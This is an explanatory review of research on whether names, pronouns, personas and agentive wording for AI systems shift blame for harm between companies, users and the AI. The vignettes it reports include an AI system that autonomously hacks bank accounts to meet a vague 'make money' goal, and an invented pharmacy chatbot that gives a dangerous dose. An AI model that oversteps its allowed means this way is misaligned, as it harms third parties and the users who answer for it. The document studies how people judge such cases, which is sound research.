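# How names, pronouns and personas for AI systems affect who is blamed for harm

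## What counts as personifying an AI system, and what does it mean to hold someone responsible?

Personifying language presents an AI system as a person. It includes human names, "he" and "she", the "I" in a chatbot's replies, job titles such as "AI employee", and verbs of thought or intention such as "decided" or "lied". Researchers mostly study it as anthropomorphism. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) define anthropomorphic language in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* as language that attributes human capabilities and characteristics to a system. Since chatbots came into everyday use, linguists, psychologists and legal scholars have asked whether personifying language changes whom people blame when an AI system contributes to harm. Some critics are sure that it does. Bender and Inie (2026), for example, argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*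 that such language obscures the accountability of the people who build and use these systems.

An invented incident helps to pin the terms down. A woman opens the chatbot on the website of a pharmacy chain, Larkfield, and types a question about how much of a common painkiller her father can take for his back. The reply contains a daily amount twice the safe limit. She passes it on, he takes it, and he spends nine days in hospital with liver damage. When she types in what happened, the next reply opens with an apology. A local newspaper could report this in at least three ways:

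- Larkfield Pharmacy sent a customer a dangerous painkiller dose through its automated chat software.
- An AI chatbot recommended a dangerous painkiller dose to a Larkfield customer.
- Mia, Larkfield's virtual nurse, told a customer that a dangerous dose was safe. She has since apologised.

The first version presents Larkfield as the doer and the software as its tool. The "AI chatbot recommended" version uses agentive framing, which presents the AI system as the doer. It mentions Larkfield only to describe the customer. The "Mia" version keeps the agentive verb and adds a name, a gendered pronoun and a job title. Together these make up a persona, a character designed by someone at Larkfield or its software supplier.

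### The forms of personifying language

Agentive framing is easy to overlook because English grammar readily allows it. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) compares two sentences about an imaginary cancer-screening product. In one, doctors saved lives by using Scan AI; in the other, Scan AI saved lives by enabling doctors to find cancers early. Both describe the same event, but the subject of "saved" changes from the doctors to Scan AI. Linguists call it grammatical metaphor when an inanimate thing takes the place in a sentence normally held by someone who acts.

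People can say that a machine processes data without picturing a mind inside it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, therefore counted verbs of action as personifying only where they imply some intention or independence ("monitor", "choose"). Their other classes are verbs of cognition ("know", "believe"), verbs of communication (a user "asks", the system "tells") and biological metaphors (neurons, synapses). The classes overlap, as they admit, since "decide" makes a program both a thinker and a doer. Verbs of communication are probably the hardest to avoid when a product's whole output is sentences. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker, though they don't go so far as to call grammar a cause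 of anthropomorphism. Grammar may only strengthen a tendency that readers already have.

Names, pronouns and titles apply to the system rather than to any one action, so they carry over from sentence to sentence. A system named Mia is still called Mia in a story about opening hours. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, reports on a firm with an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with some independence) called Kevin, where people respond to an error by saying "Kevin made a mistake". A job title can also accompany a real change in how the work is done. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, use "AI employee" only for a system that an organisation has given a standing role, with data access, set tasks or some authority to act. They note that the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that a person operates.

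Experimenters choose which of these forms to vary, which limits what their results can show. Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read versions of a short story that differ in chosen details and then judge it. In Petersen and Almor's story, a medical chatbot's output included a dangerous home cure; several people went to hospital and one died. In the agentive version, the chatbot "tried to provide" good advice from "what it knew" and then "made an error". In the other, a company created the chatbot and the advice drew on the company's data. Both groups read about "Dr. A.I.", so the comparison tests the effect of the grammar but not of the humanlike title.

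Wiles and colleagues varied far more at once. Some managers in their study read that "you used an AI tool" to draft a set of budgets. Others read that ALEX-3, "your AI employee", had drafted them, had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisational chart. Because the name, the title, the place in the hierarchy and the subject of the verb all changed together, any effect can be attributed only to the combination.

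### Language about a system and language from it

The examples so far have been words that people use about an AI system, but a chatbot also produces text of its own. Inie and colleagues call these two kinds of anthropomorphization "by description" and "by design". Journalists, politicians and copywriters control the description. Developers and deployers control the design, including whether replies use "I", whether the product has a name and a voice, and how it handles a complaint. The woman with the sick father experienced the design of Larkfield's chatbot directly, while a newspaper reader sees only a description of it. When a reporter writes that "Mia told her", a name that was part of the design becomes part of the description.

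In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) identified 19 types of expression in the replies of language technologies that can make a product seem humanlike. They collected 395 cases from 50 sources, including news articles, research papers and social media posts. Each case paired one user input with one reply from a product that somebody had described as humanlike or harmful. They worked in batches of ten sources and stopped when new batches yielded no new types of expression.

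Some personifying language is obvious, such as claims to emotions, a personality, a body, or a friendship with the user. In one reply, Google's Gemini affirmed that it experiences "qualia", or felt sensations, when eating pizza. Other examples are easy to miss, such as "try", which implies an effort that might fail, and "not quite sure", which implies a speaker who knows the limits of their own knowledge. To help people spot such cases, DeVrio and colleagues offer five "lenses" for checking whether a text suggests inner states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy, or skill in communicating.

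Several of the 19 types bear on blame. Apologies and acceptances of fault, which the team classes as expressions of morality, may suggest that a system can answer for what it did. For example, one refusal from Microsoft's Bing Chat began "Sorry! That's on me". The team classes a Meta AI reply that described an earlier answer as "an error on my part" as self-assessment, and promises to do better as expressions of intention. Mia's apology belongs with these examples, and the newspaper could print that "she" apologised even if nobody at Larkfield had.

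Disclaimers do not fully undo the effect. "I'm just a language model!" still uses an "I" that describes itself, and DeVrio and colleagues list it as potentially anthropomorphic. Their collection also includes a reply from Tessa, a chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association and a real counterpart to Mia. The reply began by professing to understand the user's concern about "weight and health". The team marked any expression that some reader might take as human, but did not test how these expressions affect readers.

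Inie and colleagues tested description by showing 954 people short pitches for imaginary products, in personifying and plain versions, and found no overall difference in which products people trusted. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested design by varying whether a system's replies used "I" or "the system". Using "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but in only one of the contexts they tried. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with 1,530 US adults in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. All three studies measured trust, which people extend before anything has gone wrong. It is unclear how that trust would affect blame afterwards. People might forgive a system they had trusted, feel let down by it, or blame the company that encouraged the trust.

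### Causing, blaming, answering and paying

"Responsible" covers several judgments, and one can apply without the others. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, drew eight of them from philosophy and psychology and wrote a survey sentence for each. They asked two groups of 200 people about these sentences, using stories adapted from real bail decisions in Florida. Four of the senses concern a role: having a task, an obligation, the authority or the skills to do something. The other four matter most after harm has occurred.

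Causing a harm is the least demanding sense of being responsible for it. The chatbot's reply helped to cause the overdose, since the father would presumably have taken less without it. His daughter also helped to cause it by passing the figure on. Blame adds a judgment of fault, and most people would say the daughter did nothing wrong. Answerability is the duty to give reasons; in the survey's wording, the agent "should justify their advice". Larkfield's managers might have to explain why they put a chatbot on a medical page even if the explanation clears them of blame. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or face a penalty for it.

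Liability can fall on a party with no moral fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, whether or not anyone was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong. By contrast, people can blame an AI system but cannot collect damages from it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that under American law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate a victim.

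Ordinary people make only some of these distinctions. Lima and colleagues' participants assigned more of the role-type responsibilities to human agents than to AI systems, but they assigned cause, blame and liability about equally to both for the same task. This means they were about as willing to say that a computer program should compensate victims as that a person should.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) shows a clearer difference between cause and blame. In its basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants scored the system at about 80 out of 100 as a cause and 78 for blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, those scores fell to 62 and 47. Participants still considered the system a cause, but they mainly blamed the user, whom they scored at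 87 for blame.

The wording of the question therefore matters as much as the wording of the story. Petersen and Almor asked how "responsible" each party was, which participants could have read as cause, blame or liability. Wiles and colleagues asked managers whom they held "accountable". Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" interchangeably with the fault a jury finds. These concepts are related but distinct, so two studies may get different results only because they asked different questions.

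### The parties

Five parties appear in this research, though seldom all in one study. In the Larkfield case, the AI system is the chatbot, the developer is the software firm that built it, and the deployer is Larkfield, which put it into service. The user is the daughter, and the victim is her father.

In real cases too, the developer and deployer can be separate companies. Nguyen and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. But they asked mock jurors to judge only the victim, deployer, user and AI system, reasoning that a developer and deployer can divide responsibility between themselves by contract. In Petersen and Almor's story, one company built and released the chatbot, and the patients were both users and victims. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' study could choose themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership or the AI system, but not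 an outside developer. The meaning of a finding that "the company" loses blame therefore depends on which parties the study included and what roles they had.

### Three ways to measure blame

The simplest method is to have participants rate each party on a separate scale. Petersen and Almor's participants rated responsibility from 1 to 100, and the averages were 70 for the company, 49 for the AI system and 43 for the patients. The total, 162, can exceed 100 because the ratings are independent, so a participant can say that several parties were each badly at fault for the same accident.

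In a forced ranking, participants order the parties by how responsible they are or, in the most basic form, name only one. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, used something close to the basic form. In a scenario where a chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants named the company as responsible, 8 the language model and 2 the user. In another, about opaque reasoning, 13 named the model and 11 the company. Counts like these are easy to understand, but they don't show how much more responsible participants thought one party was than another. Someone who thinks the company barely more at fault than the model counts the same as someone who thinks the model blameless. A party can also move up a ranking only if another moves down. Some participants in the study could not settle on a single source of responsibility.

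The remaining method has participants divide 100 points among the parties. Wiles and colleagues used it for accountability and Nguyen and colleagues for fault, where it copies the task of an American jury. Here a rise in the AI system's share lowers someone else's by arithmetic. Suppose a reader of the Larkfield story, judging only three parties, responds to the agentive wording by blaming the chatbot a little:

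| Measure and wording | Larkfield | Daughter | Chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, tool wording | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Shares, agentive wording | 56 | 24 | 20 | 100 |
| Independent ratings, tool wording | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent ratings, agentive wording | 75 | 35 | 20 | 130 |

When blame is divided into shares, Larkfield's share drops by 14 points although the reader thinks no better of it than before. The ratio between Larkfield and the daughter is still 70 to 30, but they now divide 80 points instead of 100. In general, a party that would hold a share *c* with no AI system on the list holds *c* × (100 − *a*)/100 once the system is given *a* points, if the other parties' proportions stay the same. With independent ratings, the same reader can blame both the chatbot and Larkfield more, perhaps because Larkfield gave customers such a chatbot.

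This matters for blame displacement, which is a fall in the blame on people or companies as the blame on the AI system rises. When participants divide a fixed total of blame, any increase in the AI system's share must lower the combined share of people and companies, so the informative result is whose share falls. Three of Nguyen and colleagues' participants assigned 10 points to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. The deployer received 47 per cent of the 85 points assigned to people and companies, and that percentage is a fairer figure to track than the 40 points.

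When people rate each party's blame separately, a higher score for the AI system doesn't force a lower one for the company, so a fall in the company's score is a finding in its own right. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) collected separate blame ratings for a medical AI system, its developer and its user, and found such a trade-off. Participants who never mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgment blamed the AI system more, while those who did mention them blamed the developer slightly more. This is a correlation, so it can't show whether people's reasons shaped their ratings or the other way around.

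Independent ratings have their own weakness, because people tend to choose round numbers. Of Petersen and Almor's 122 participants, 18 gave the company the maximum rating of 100, so no change in wording could have raised their ratings. Participants' ratings of the AI system clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so the average of 49 describes rather few of them. It falls between the ratings of people who seem to think a program cannot be responsible for anything and those of people who hold it fully responsible.

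## Why might a word change who gets blamed?

Psychologists have studied two ways wording could shift blame. Grammar can present one party as the doer of a harm and leave another out of the sentence. Personifying language can also lead readers to picture a mind in the system, and people mostly reserve blame for things with minds. "Mia told a customer" both supplies a doer and makes it sound like a person, but the two ideas still need separate evidence.

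### Who toppled the candle?

In one of the best-known experiments on grammar and blame, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. In the agentive version, she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and differed only in whether the verbs were transitive (someone topples something) or intransitive (something topples).

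Readers of the agentive version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other group rated it at 4.01. The agentive group also wanted her to pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, while the others said $689. Both differences were about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

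Fausey and Boroditsky also tested whether readers of the agentive version charged Mrs Smith more only because they blamed her more. They told another 179 students that an independent panel had already scored her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale that ran to 8. The average payment rose with the panel's score, from $426 at the lowest to $974 at the highest, but readers of the agentive version still charged her $153 more overall than readers of the non-agentive version.

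These students knew only what they had read, so the two groups may have imagined different accidents. The last study therefore used a famous event that people could watch. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television. Online, 589 people read either that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that the snap unfastened and the bodice tore. About two-thirds of them also watched the video. All of them then divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake's share was 39 per cent with the first wording and 30 per cent with the second, while the share for chance rose from 34 to 43 per cent. The effect was the same whether or not people watched the video. The wording did not change Jackson's share, or the fines that participants set for her and for the broadcaster, CBS.

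So the blame moved only between a man and bad luck. Agentive framing of an AI system is more complicated, because it usually replaces one doer with another. Changing "Larkfield sent a customer a dangerous dose through its chat software" to "an AI chatbot recommended a dangerous dose" puts the chatbot in the role Mrs Smith had in the agentive story, which should raise the chatbot's blame. It also removes Larkfield from that role, as the non-agentive story did with Mrs Smith, which should lower Larkfield's blame. Fausey and Boroditsky's results make both effects plausible, but they don't show whether readers treat a chatbot as they treat a diner, or whether any blame Larkfield avoids goes to the chatbot or to chance.

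It is also unclear why the wording affects blame. Readers may picture the scene differently, or they may take the verb as a hint, since a writer who chooses "she toppled the candle" probably thinks she was at fault. Fausey and Boroditsky accept that such hints could contribute. A later experiment suggests that the hint would often be accurate. Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023), in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, showed people an event and asked them to describe it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional used transitive verbs more often.

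Real-world records are hard to interpret. In killing trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, juries convicted in 65 per cent of the cases whose records contain "killed" and 56 per cent of those with "died". In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) studied more than 22,000 forum posts and likewise found grammatical differences between those that drew different verdicts. The verbs may have influenced the verdicts, or clearer guilt may have led people to use more direct verbs.

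Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both restaurant experiments in English with American adults and got the original results. They had less success with Croatian students. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a thesis that Tonković supervised, reports the effect sizes for the first experiment. The wording shifted blame by 0.58 of a standard deviation in English and 0.18 in Croatian. It shifted payment by 0.47 in English and had no detectable effect on payment in Croatian.

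Posavec then wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian and tested them on 462 people. The agentive wording raised blame in four stories and punishment in none. The results may be weaker because of the language, local customs about who pays for an accident in a restaurant, or the particular stories. Until someone tests a similar range of stories in English, we can't reliably use the restaurant fire story to predict the size of the effect in a story about a chatbot.

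### From harm to blame, step by step

People don't blame every doer. A falling branch can kill someone, and nobody thinks the branch at fault. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out what else people consider. In their Path Model of Blame, a person who notices that something bad has happened works through a series of judgments:

1. Causation: did some agent bring it about? If not, people may be upset, but they have nobody to blame.
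2. Intention: did the agent do it on purpose? If so, blame depends on the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse.
3. Obligation: if the agent did not do it on purpose, should the agent have prevented it?
4. Capacity: could the agent have prevented it? This includes knowing enough to see the harm coming.

In the Larkfield case, the company helped to cause the overdose by putting a chatbot on a medical page. It didn't mean to hurt anyone, so the judgment depends on whether it should and could have prevented the harm. A pharmacy ought to give safe doses, and Larkfield could have tested the software or blocked questions about dosage, so most people would probably blame it. The daughter had little reason to doubt a pharmacy's figure, so she could have done little to prevent the overdose.

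A reader who sees the chatbot as a tool will consider only whether it caused the harm. Mind perception, which means attributing to something the capacity to plan and act (agency) or to feel (experience), can lead the reader to later steps in the path, because something that plans could intend a harm, or foresee it and hold back. The link to obligation is less obvious, because readers would have to think of the chatbot as something that can have duties. A title such as "virtual nurse" might encourage that.

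Some people refer to mental states when they explain their judgments. Carro and Lagnado had 50 people explain their ratings for the story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. About 26 per cent of the explanations referred to intention or foresight, 20 per cent to autonomy, and another 18 per cent to a broken norm.

### Does a mind attract blame?

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested the link between perceived minds and blame in three studies. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They rated how far the AI system had abilities such as planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions. They also divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the system, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point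 of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the system's share was about 4 percentage points higher and the company's about 3 points lower.

The AI system's share of the blame was more closely tied to how much participants thought it could feel than to how much they thought it could plan. Joo's explanation is that someone has to understand other people's feelings to grasp how an action affects them. But the study measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so some participants may have decided to blame the system first and credited it with a mind afterwards.

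The second study, with 163 people, changed the description. Some read about an AI system called Tay, which either decided the order in which a university's medical workers received COVID-19 vaccines or censored news. Tay was described as "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog and a favourite film. Others read about an unnamed program. The persona raised the average rating of the system's mind from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, which is still low. Blame on the system rose by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated each party separately this time, and the company, the programmers and the government did not lose blame. Their ratings were slightly higher, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

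Joo presents this as a test of mind perception, but the two versions also differed in grammar. In one version, "Tay determined the order", while in the other the university's program "was used to determine" it. The extra blame could therefore have come from the persona, the verb or both.

In the third study, 101 people read about a video company whose AI system showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. For half of them, the system was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100 per cent of the blame, and they gave Tony a larger share than the unnamed system and the company a smaller one. The evidence is thin, because both results only just reached statistical significance in a test for change in the predicted direction, and neither would have reached the usual threshold in a test for change in either direction.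 The company also received more blame than the system, even when the system was Tony.

Across the three studies, participants blamed the company less only when the shares of blame they assigned had to add up to 100. Joo suggests that people may find it harder to weigh the parties' separate roles when they rate them freely. The simpler explanation is that, with a fixed total, giving more blame to one party leaves less for the others.

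In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) studied anger as well as blame. Across eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. This was mainly because participants thought a human recruiter who turned women away was probably motivated by prejudice, and they were less ready to think that of an algorithm. In the Path Model's terms, the algorithm had no bad reasons that people could condemn.

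Participants in the study by Bigman and colleagues were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human recruiter had. This complicates the view that companies gain by making their systems seem like people. If a machine's apparent lack of motive protects its owner, a persona that suggests motives might remove some of that protection. However, people may expect an employer to answer for its human staff, and a named chatbot may not prompt the same expectation.

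### Three predictions

The Path Model doesn't treat blame as a fixed quantity. People can work through the steps for the chatbot, find it at fault, then work through them again for Larkfield and find it equally at fault. Whether Larkfield escapes depends on whether the chatbot's apparent mind changes any of the answers about Larkfield. There are three main possibilities:

- Blame moves from the company to the machine. Readers who think that Mia made her own decision may conclude that Larkfield did less to cause the harm, or could not have foreseen it. This is blame displacement.
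- The machine attracts blame and the company loses none. Readers judge Mia more harshly, but Larkfield still chose the software and still failed to check it.
- People become angrier at everyone. A harm that looks deliberate is more shocking than a malfunction, and Larkfield is the company that put Mia in front of patients.

Wording might also have no effect, particularly on readers who already have a firm view of what a chatbot is. Of Joo's three studies, only the one about Tay used the separate ratings needed to tell these outcomes apart. Its results fit added blame best, but it was too small to rule out a modest rise or fall in blame for the company.

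The predictions may each hold in different cases. Displacement seems most likely when readers know little about what the company did, because they can then attribute the harm to a machine that sounds independent. If they already know that the company skipped its safety checks, a persona gives them little reason to excuse the company.

### Whom people blame before the wording changes

How much blame a company could lose depends on how much it receives to begin with. Carro and Lagnado's experiments, from March 2026, give some idea, because they changed what each party did while the AI system remained an unnamed "AI". Participants scored each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100:

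| Who chose the hacking, and what the developer did | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose it; story omits the developer | 87 | 47 | – |
| User chose it; developer ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI system chose it; story omits the developer | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI system chose it; developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People put a good deal of blame on an AI system even when it has no name or persona. But when the story includes the developer, they blame the developer more than the system, even if the system chose the crime. Adding the developer lowered the user's blame score from 50 to 36, although in this version the user also left the system unsupervised to go grocery shopping. The system's score did not reliably change.

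The wording of these stories was not neutral. In stories where the AI system chose the hacking, participants read that it "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously". The developer still scored 82, but it had also neglected its safety testing. People might judge a careful developer much less harshly.

Another experiment gives displacement more support. Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though each party had its own scale. The added component seems to have made the user look less important. That version did not include the developer, so it is unknown whether a company's blame would also fall.

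The AI system also received less blame than a human for the same act. When the roles were reversed and an AI system told a man to make money quickly, he chose to hack the bank and scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the system when it made that choice. More independence didn't raise the system's score. In one version, the user only mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the system formed the goal of getting money on its own. The system scored 73, and the user still scored 49.

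People judge inventors in fiction no more favorably than Carro and Lagnado's developer. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (Stonehouse and Friedman, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 2,499 people, mostly using stories like *Frankenstein*. In one story, a biologist named Eliza builds a living creature called Krugon from human body parts. While she is away, Krugon leaves the laboratory and finds a dog in a pond. He drowns the dog in one version and saves it from drowning in the other. Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon when he had drowned the dog.

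Participants may have called Eliza the owner only because they had no other way to criticise her. Stonehouse and Friedman therefore ran an experiment that let participants choose between combinations of ownership and blame, such as Eliza being to blame without owning Krugon. After the drowning, participants most strongly endorsed the statement that she owned him and deserved the blame. Ownership brought her few advantages, since when Krugon was dangerous, participants gave her a weaker claim to the profits a circus made from displaying him. Stonehouse and Friedman suggest that calling someone an owner can be a way of marking them as responsible. The pattern did not hold when Eliza had hoped to make a peaceful creature, because participants then tended to call her the owner whatever it did.

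Krugon has a name, and in several of the stories he is called "he" and has roughly human intelligence. He also acts while his maker, Eliza, is elsewhere. None of this led people to treat him as a free agent who alone was to blame for his crimes. But every story mentions Eliza in its first sentence, and Carro and Lagnado's stories spell out the developer's failings. A newspaper reader who learns only that "Mia told a customer" has to think of the maker unprompted.

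The effect also appeared for a vine, a mould, a land-roving octopus and a cross between a bear and a gorilla. It did not clearly extend to robots. One supplementary experiment found no difference between harmful and helpful robots, and another gave mixed results. Stonehouse and Friedman think that people may already assume robots have owners, which would leave little room for harm to strengthen that belief. They are less sure about generative AI, which has no single body and may not seem like something anyone can own.

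## Does describing an AI system as an agent move blame away from its maker?

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence that describing an AI as an agent can change how people divide responsibility. The study, published after Christie's auctioned an AI-generated portrait for more than $430,000, described AI to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how humanlike people thought the AI was, which affected how they divided the credit. But selling a portrait doesn't hurt anyone, so it remained unclear whether a company could escape blame in the same way.

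Petersen and Almor studied this question using the story of Dr. A.I., the chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. They recruited 157 people from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of 122, excluding 35 who did not finish or could not retell the story afterwards. Of those analysed, 57 had read the version that described the chatbot as an agent and 65 had read the version that described it as the company's instrument.

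Petersen and Almor expected the agentive wording to raise the chatbot's responsibility and lower the company's. They expected the effect to be strongest among people who knew little about AI, because someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works is likely to accept however it is described. Earlier research on robots gave this some support. Kopp and colleagues had found that factory workers thought a robot was more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" through the lunch break than when they read about the UR-5 in idle mode. In a later experiment, technology students showed no such difference.

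On average, the two groups of students gave nearly the same ratings:

| Responsibility, from 1 to 100 | Agentive version | Instrument version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 | +2.8 |
| AI system | 49.9 | 49.1 | +0.8 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 | +0.7 |

The company's rating was slightly higher in the agentive group, not lower as predicted. With so few participants, these averages are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that would fit the data) runs from 5 points lower to 11 points higher for the company, and from 12 lower to 13 higher for the AI system. In the restaurant story, agentive wording moved Mrs Smith's blame by about half a standard deviation, which here would be 11 points for the company and 17 for the AI system. An average shift that large in the predicted direction is unlikely for either party.

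The two versions differed in content as well as grammar. Only readers of the instrument version learned that the company had supplied the data, and only the agentive version contained the word "error". Both versions ended with families preparing a lawsuit against the company, which may have kept readers' attention on it regardless of the grammar. The company's name, Health A.I., is easy to confuse with Dr. A.I., and Petersen and Almor did not exclude participants who mixed them up.

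### What the statistical model adds

The evidence for an effect therefore depends on a statistical model. Because the ratings clustered at a few round numbers, Petersen and Almor chose a model that uses only the order of the ratings to estimate how much each factor raises the odds of a higher one. The factors were the wording, each student's self-rated experience with AI (on a logarithmic scale), and an interaction between the two, which lets the effect of the wording vary with experience.

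The results for the AI system were close to what the researchers had predicted. Less experienced students generally held it more responsible, with an average rating of 60 from the least experienced quarter and 34 from the most experienced quarter. There was also a statistically significant interaction between experience and the version students read (p = 0.032). Inexperienced students held the AI system more responsible when they read the agentive version, while experienced students tended to hold it less responsible. These opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average, which could be why the overall ratings looked the same.

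"Experienced" is relative here, since the median student rated their experience at 10 out of 100 and the most common answer was 0. Petersen and Almor acknowledge that software engineers, for example, might respond quite differently.

The results for the company are harder to interpret. Petersen and Almor report a "main effect" of wording, and conclude that all participants held the company less responsible in the agentive version, the experienced ones most of all. A main effect sounds like an average effect, but in a model with an interaction it is something else. The model's estimate for any one person is:

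effect of wording = *m* + *i* × log(experience)

Here *m* is the main effect and *i* is the interaction. When log(experience) is zero, the interaction term is also zero, so *m* is the effect for people at that point on the scale, normally the bottom. Suppose agentive wording lowered the company's rating by 6 points among people with no experience, did not change it among people in the middle, and raised it by 6 points among the most experienced. The main effect would be −6, but if the three groups were the same size, the average effect would be zero.

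In Petersen and Almor's model for the company, the main effect is negative (z = −2.01) and its interaction with experience is positive (z = 2.42). A z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as statistically significant. Because the signs are opposite, the negative effect shrinks as experience rises and may eventually reverse.

The meaning of these numbers depends on which version is the baseline in the statistical model. If the instrument version is the baseline, inexperienced students blamed the company less when they read the agentive version, and this effect faded with experience. If the agentive version is the baseline, inexperienced students blamed the company more when they read the agentive version, and only students with more experience blamed it less.

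The second reading seems more likely. The main effect is also negative in the model for the AI system (z = −1.86), where Petersen and Almor say that inexperienced students rated the AI system higher in the agentive version. Both can be true only if the agentive version is the baseline. The second reading would also explain why the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agentive group.

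If so, inexperienced readers blamed both the chatbot and its maker more when the chatbot was the grammatical agent. The wording would then have increased the maker's blame instead of shifting it to the chatbot. Petersen and Almor have published their data, so a reanalysis could settle the question.

A new sample would be better still. Petersen and Almor had no target for the number of participants, and they justify stopping at 122 by saying that the estimated size of the effect on the AI system's ratings had barely changed over the last 15 participants. But by then each new student made up less than 1 per cent of the sample, so the estimate would probably have looked steady even if it were wrong.

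### Effects on reading

People who rate responsibility on a scale have time to reflect, and they may correct a first impression they think is silly. A student who knows that chatbots are software might picture Dr. A.I. as a careless doctor while reading and still rate its responsibility as zero. Eye-tracking, which records where readers look and for how long, can pick up impressions that people would not report.

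Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), used eye-tracking and ratings. Framing AI systems as agents made it easier for readers to process sentences in which an AI system was the subject of a verb that normally takes a living subject. In March 2025, Petersen gave a related conference talk on how grammatical metaphor makes AI systems seem more animate while people are still reading the sentence.

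In the dissertation's ratings, agentive framing could also increase the AI system's perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. It reduced "negative agency bias", the tendency to suspect that an agent is behind bad events more than good ones. Petersen takes this reduction as a sign that readers saw the AI system as an agent rather than an object. This makes sense if bad outcomes lead people to look for an agent, but these readers already had one in mind.

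Petersen concludes that agentive framing carries a high risk of unconscious anthropomorphism, especially among readers who already hold anthropomorphic beliefs. In the Dr. A.I. experiment, however, participants' general tendency to anthropomorphise, measured by a standard questionnaire, did not help to predict whom they held responsible.

These findings make it more plausible that agentive grammar affects how readers picture an AI system, and that the effect starts before they think about blame. But the findings concern only how readers see the system. A reader could find "the chatbot decided" natural and still think the company should pay compensation.

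### What a correlation can show

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim that blame moves away from the maker. In its second study, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did both good and bad things. The assistant was highly, slightly or not at all anthropomorphic. Participants then rated how responsible several parties were, including the assistant's creators.

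Anthropomorphism led participants to blame the assistant more. Those who held the AI system more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible, with a strong negative correlation of −0.68. Mello and colleagues present this as strong evidence that people shift responsibility from the company to the machine.

However, the correlation compares people with each other, and it could appear even if they had all read the same description. Some people think a machine can't be responsible for anything, so they might rate the assistant at 5 and the company at 90. Others might consider the assistant partly independent and rate it at 60 and the company at 50. Across a few hundred such people, the correlation would be strongly negative.

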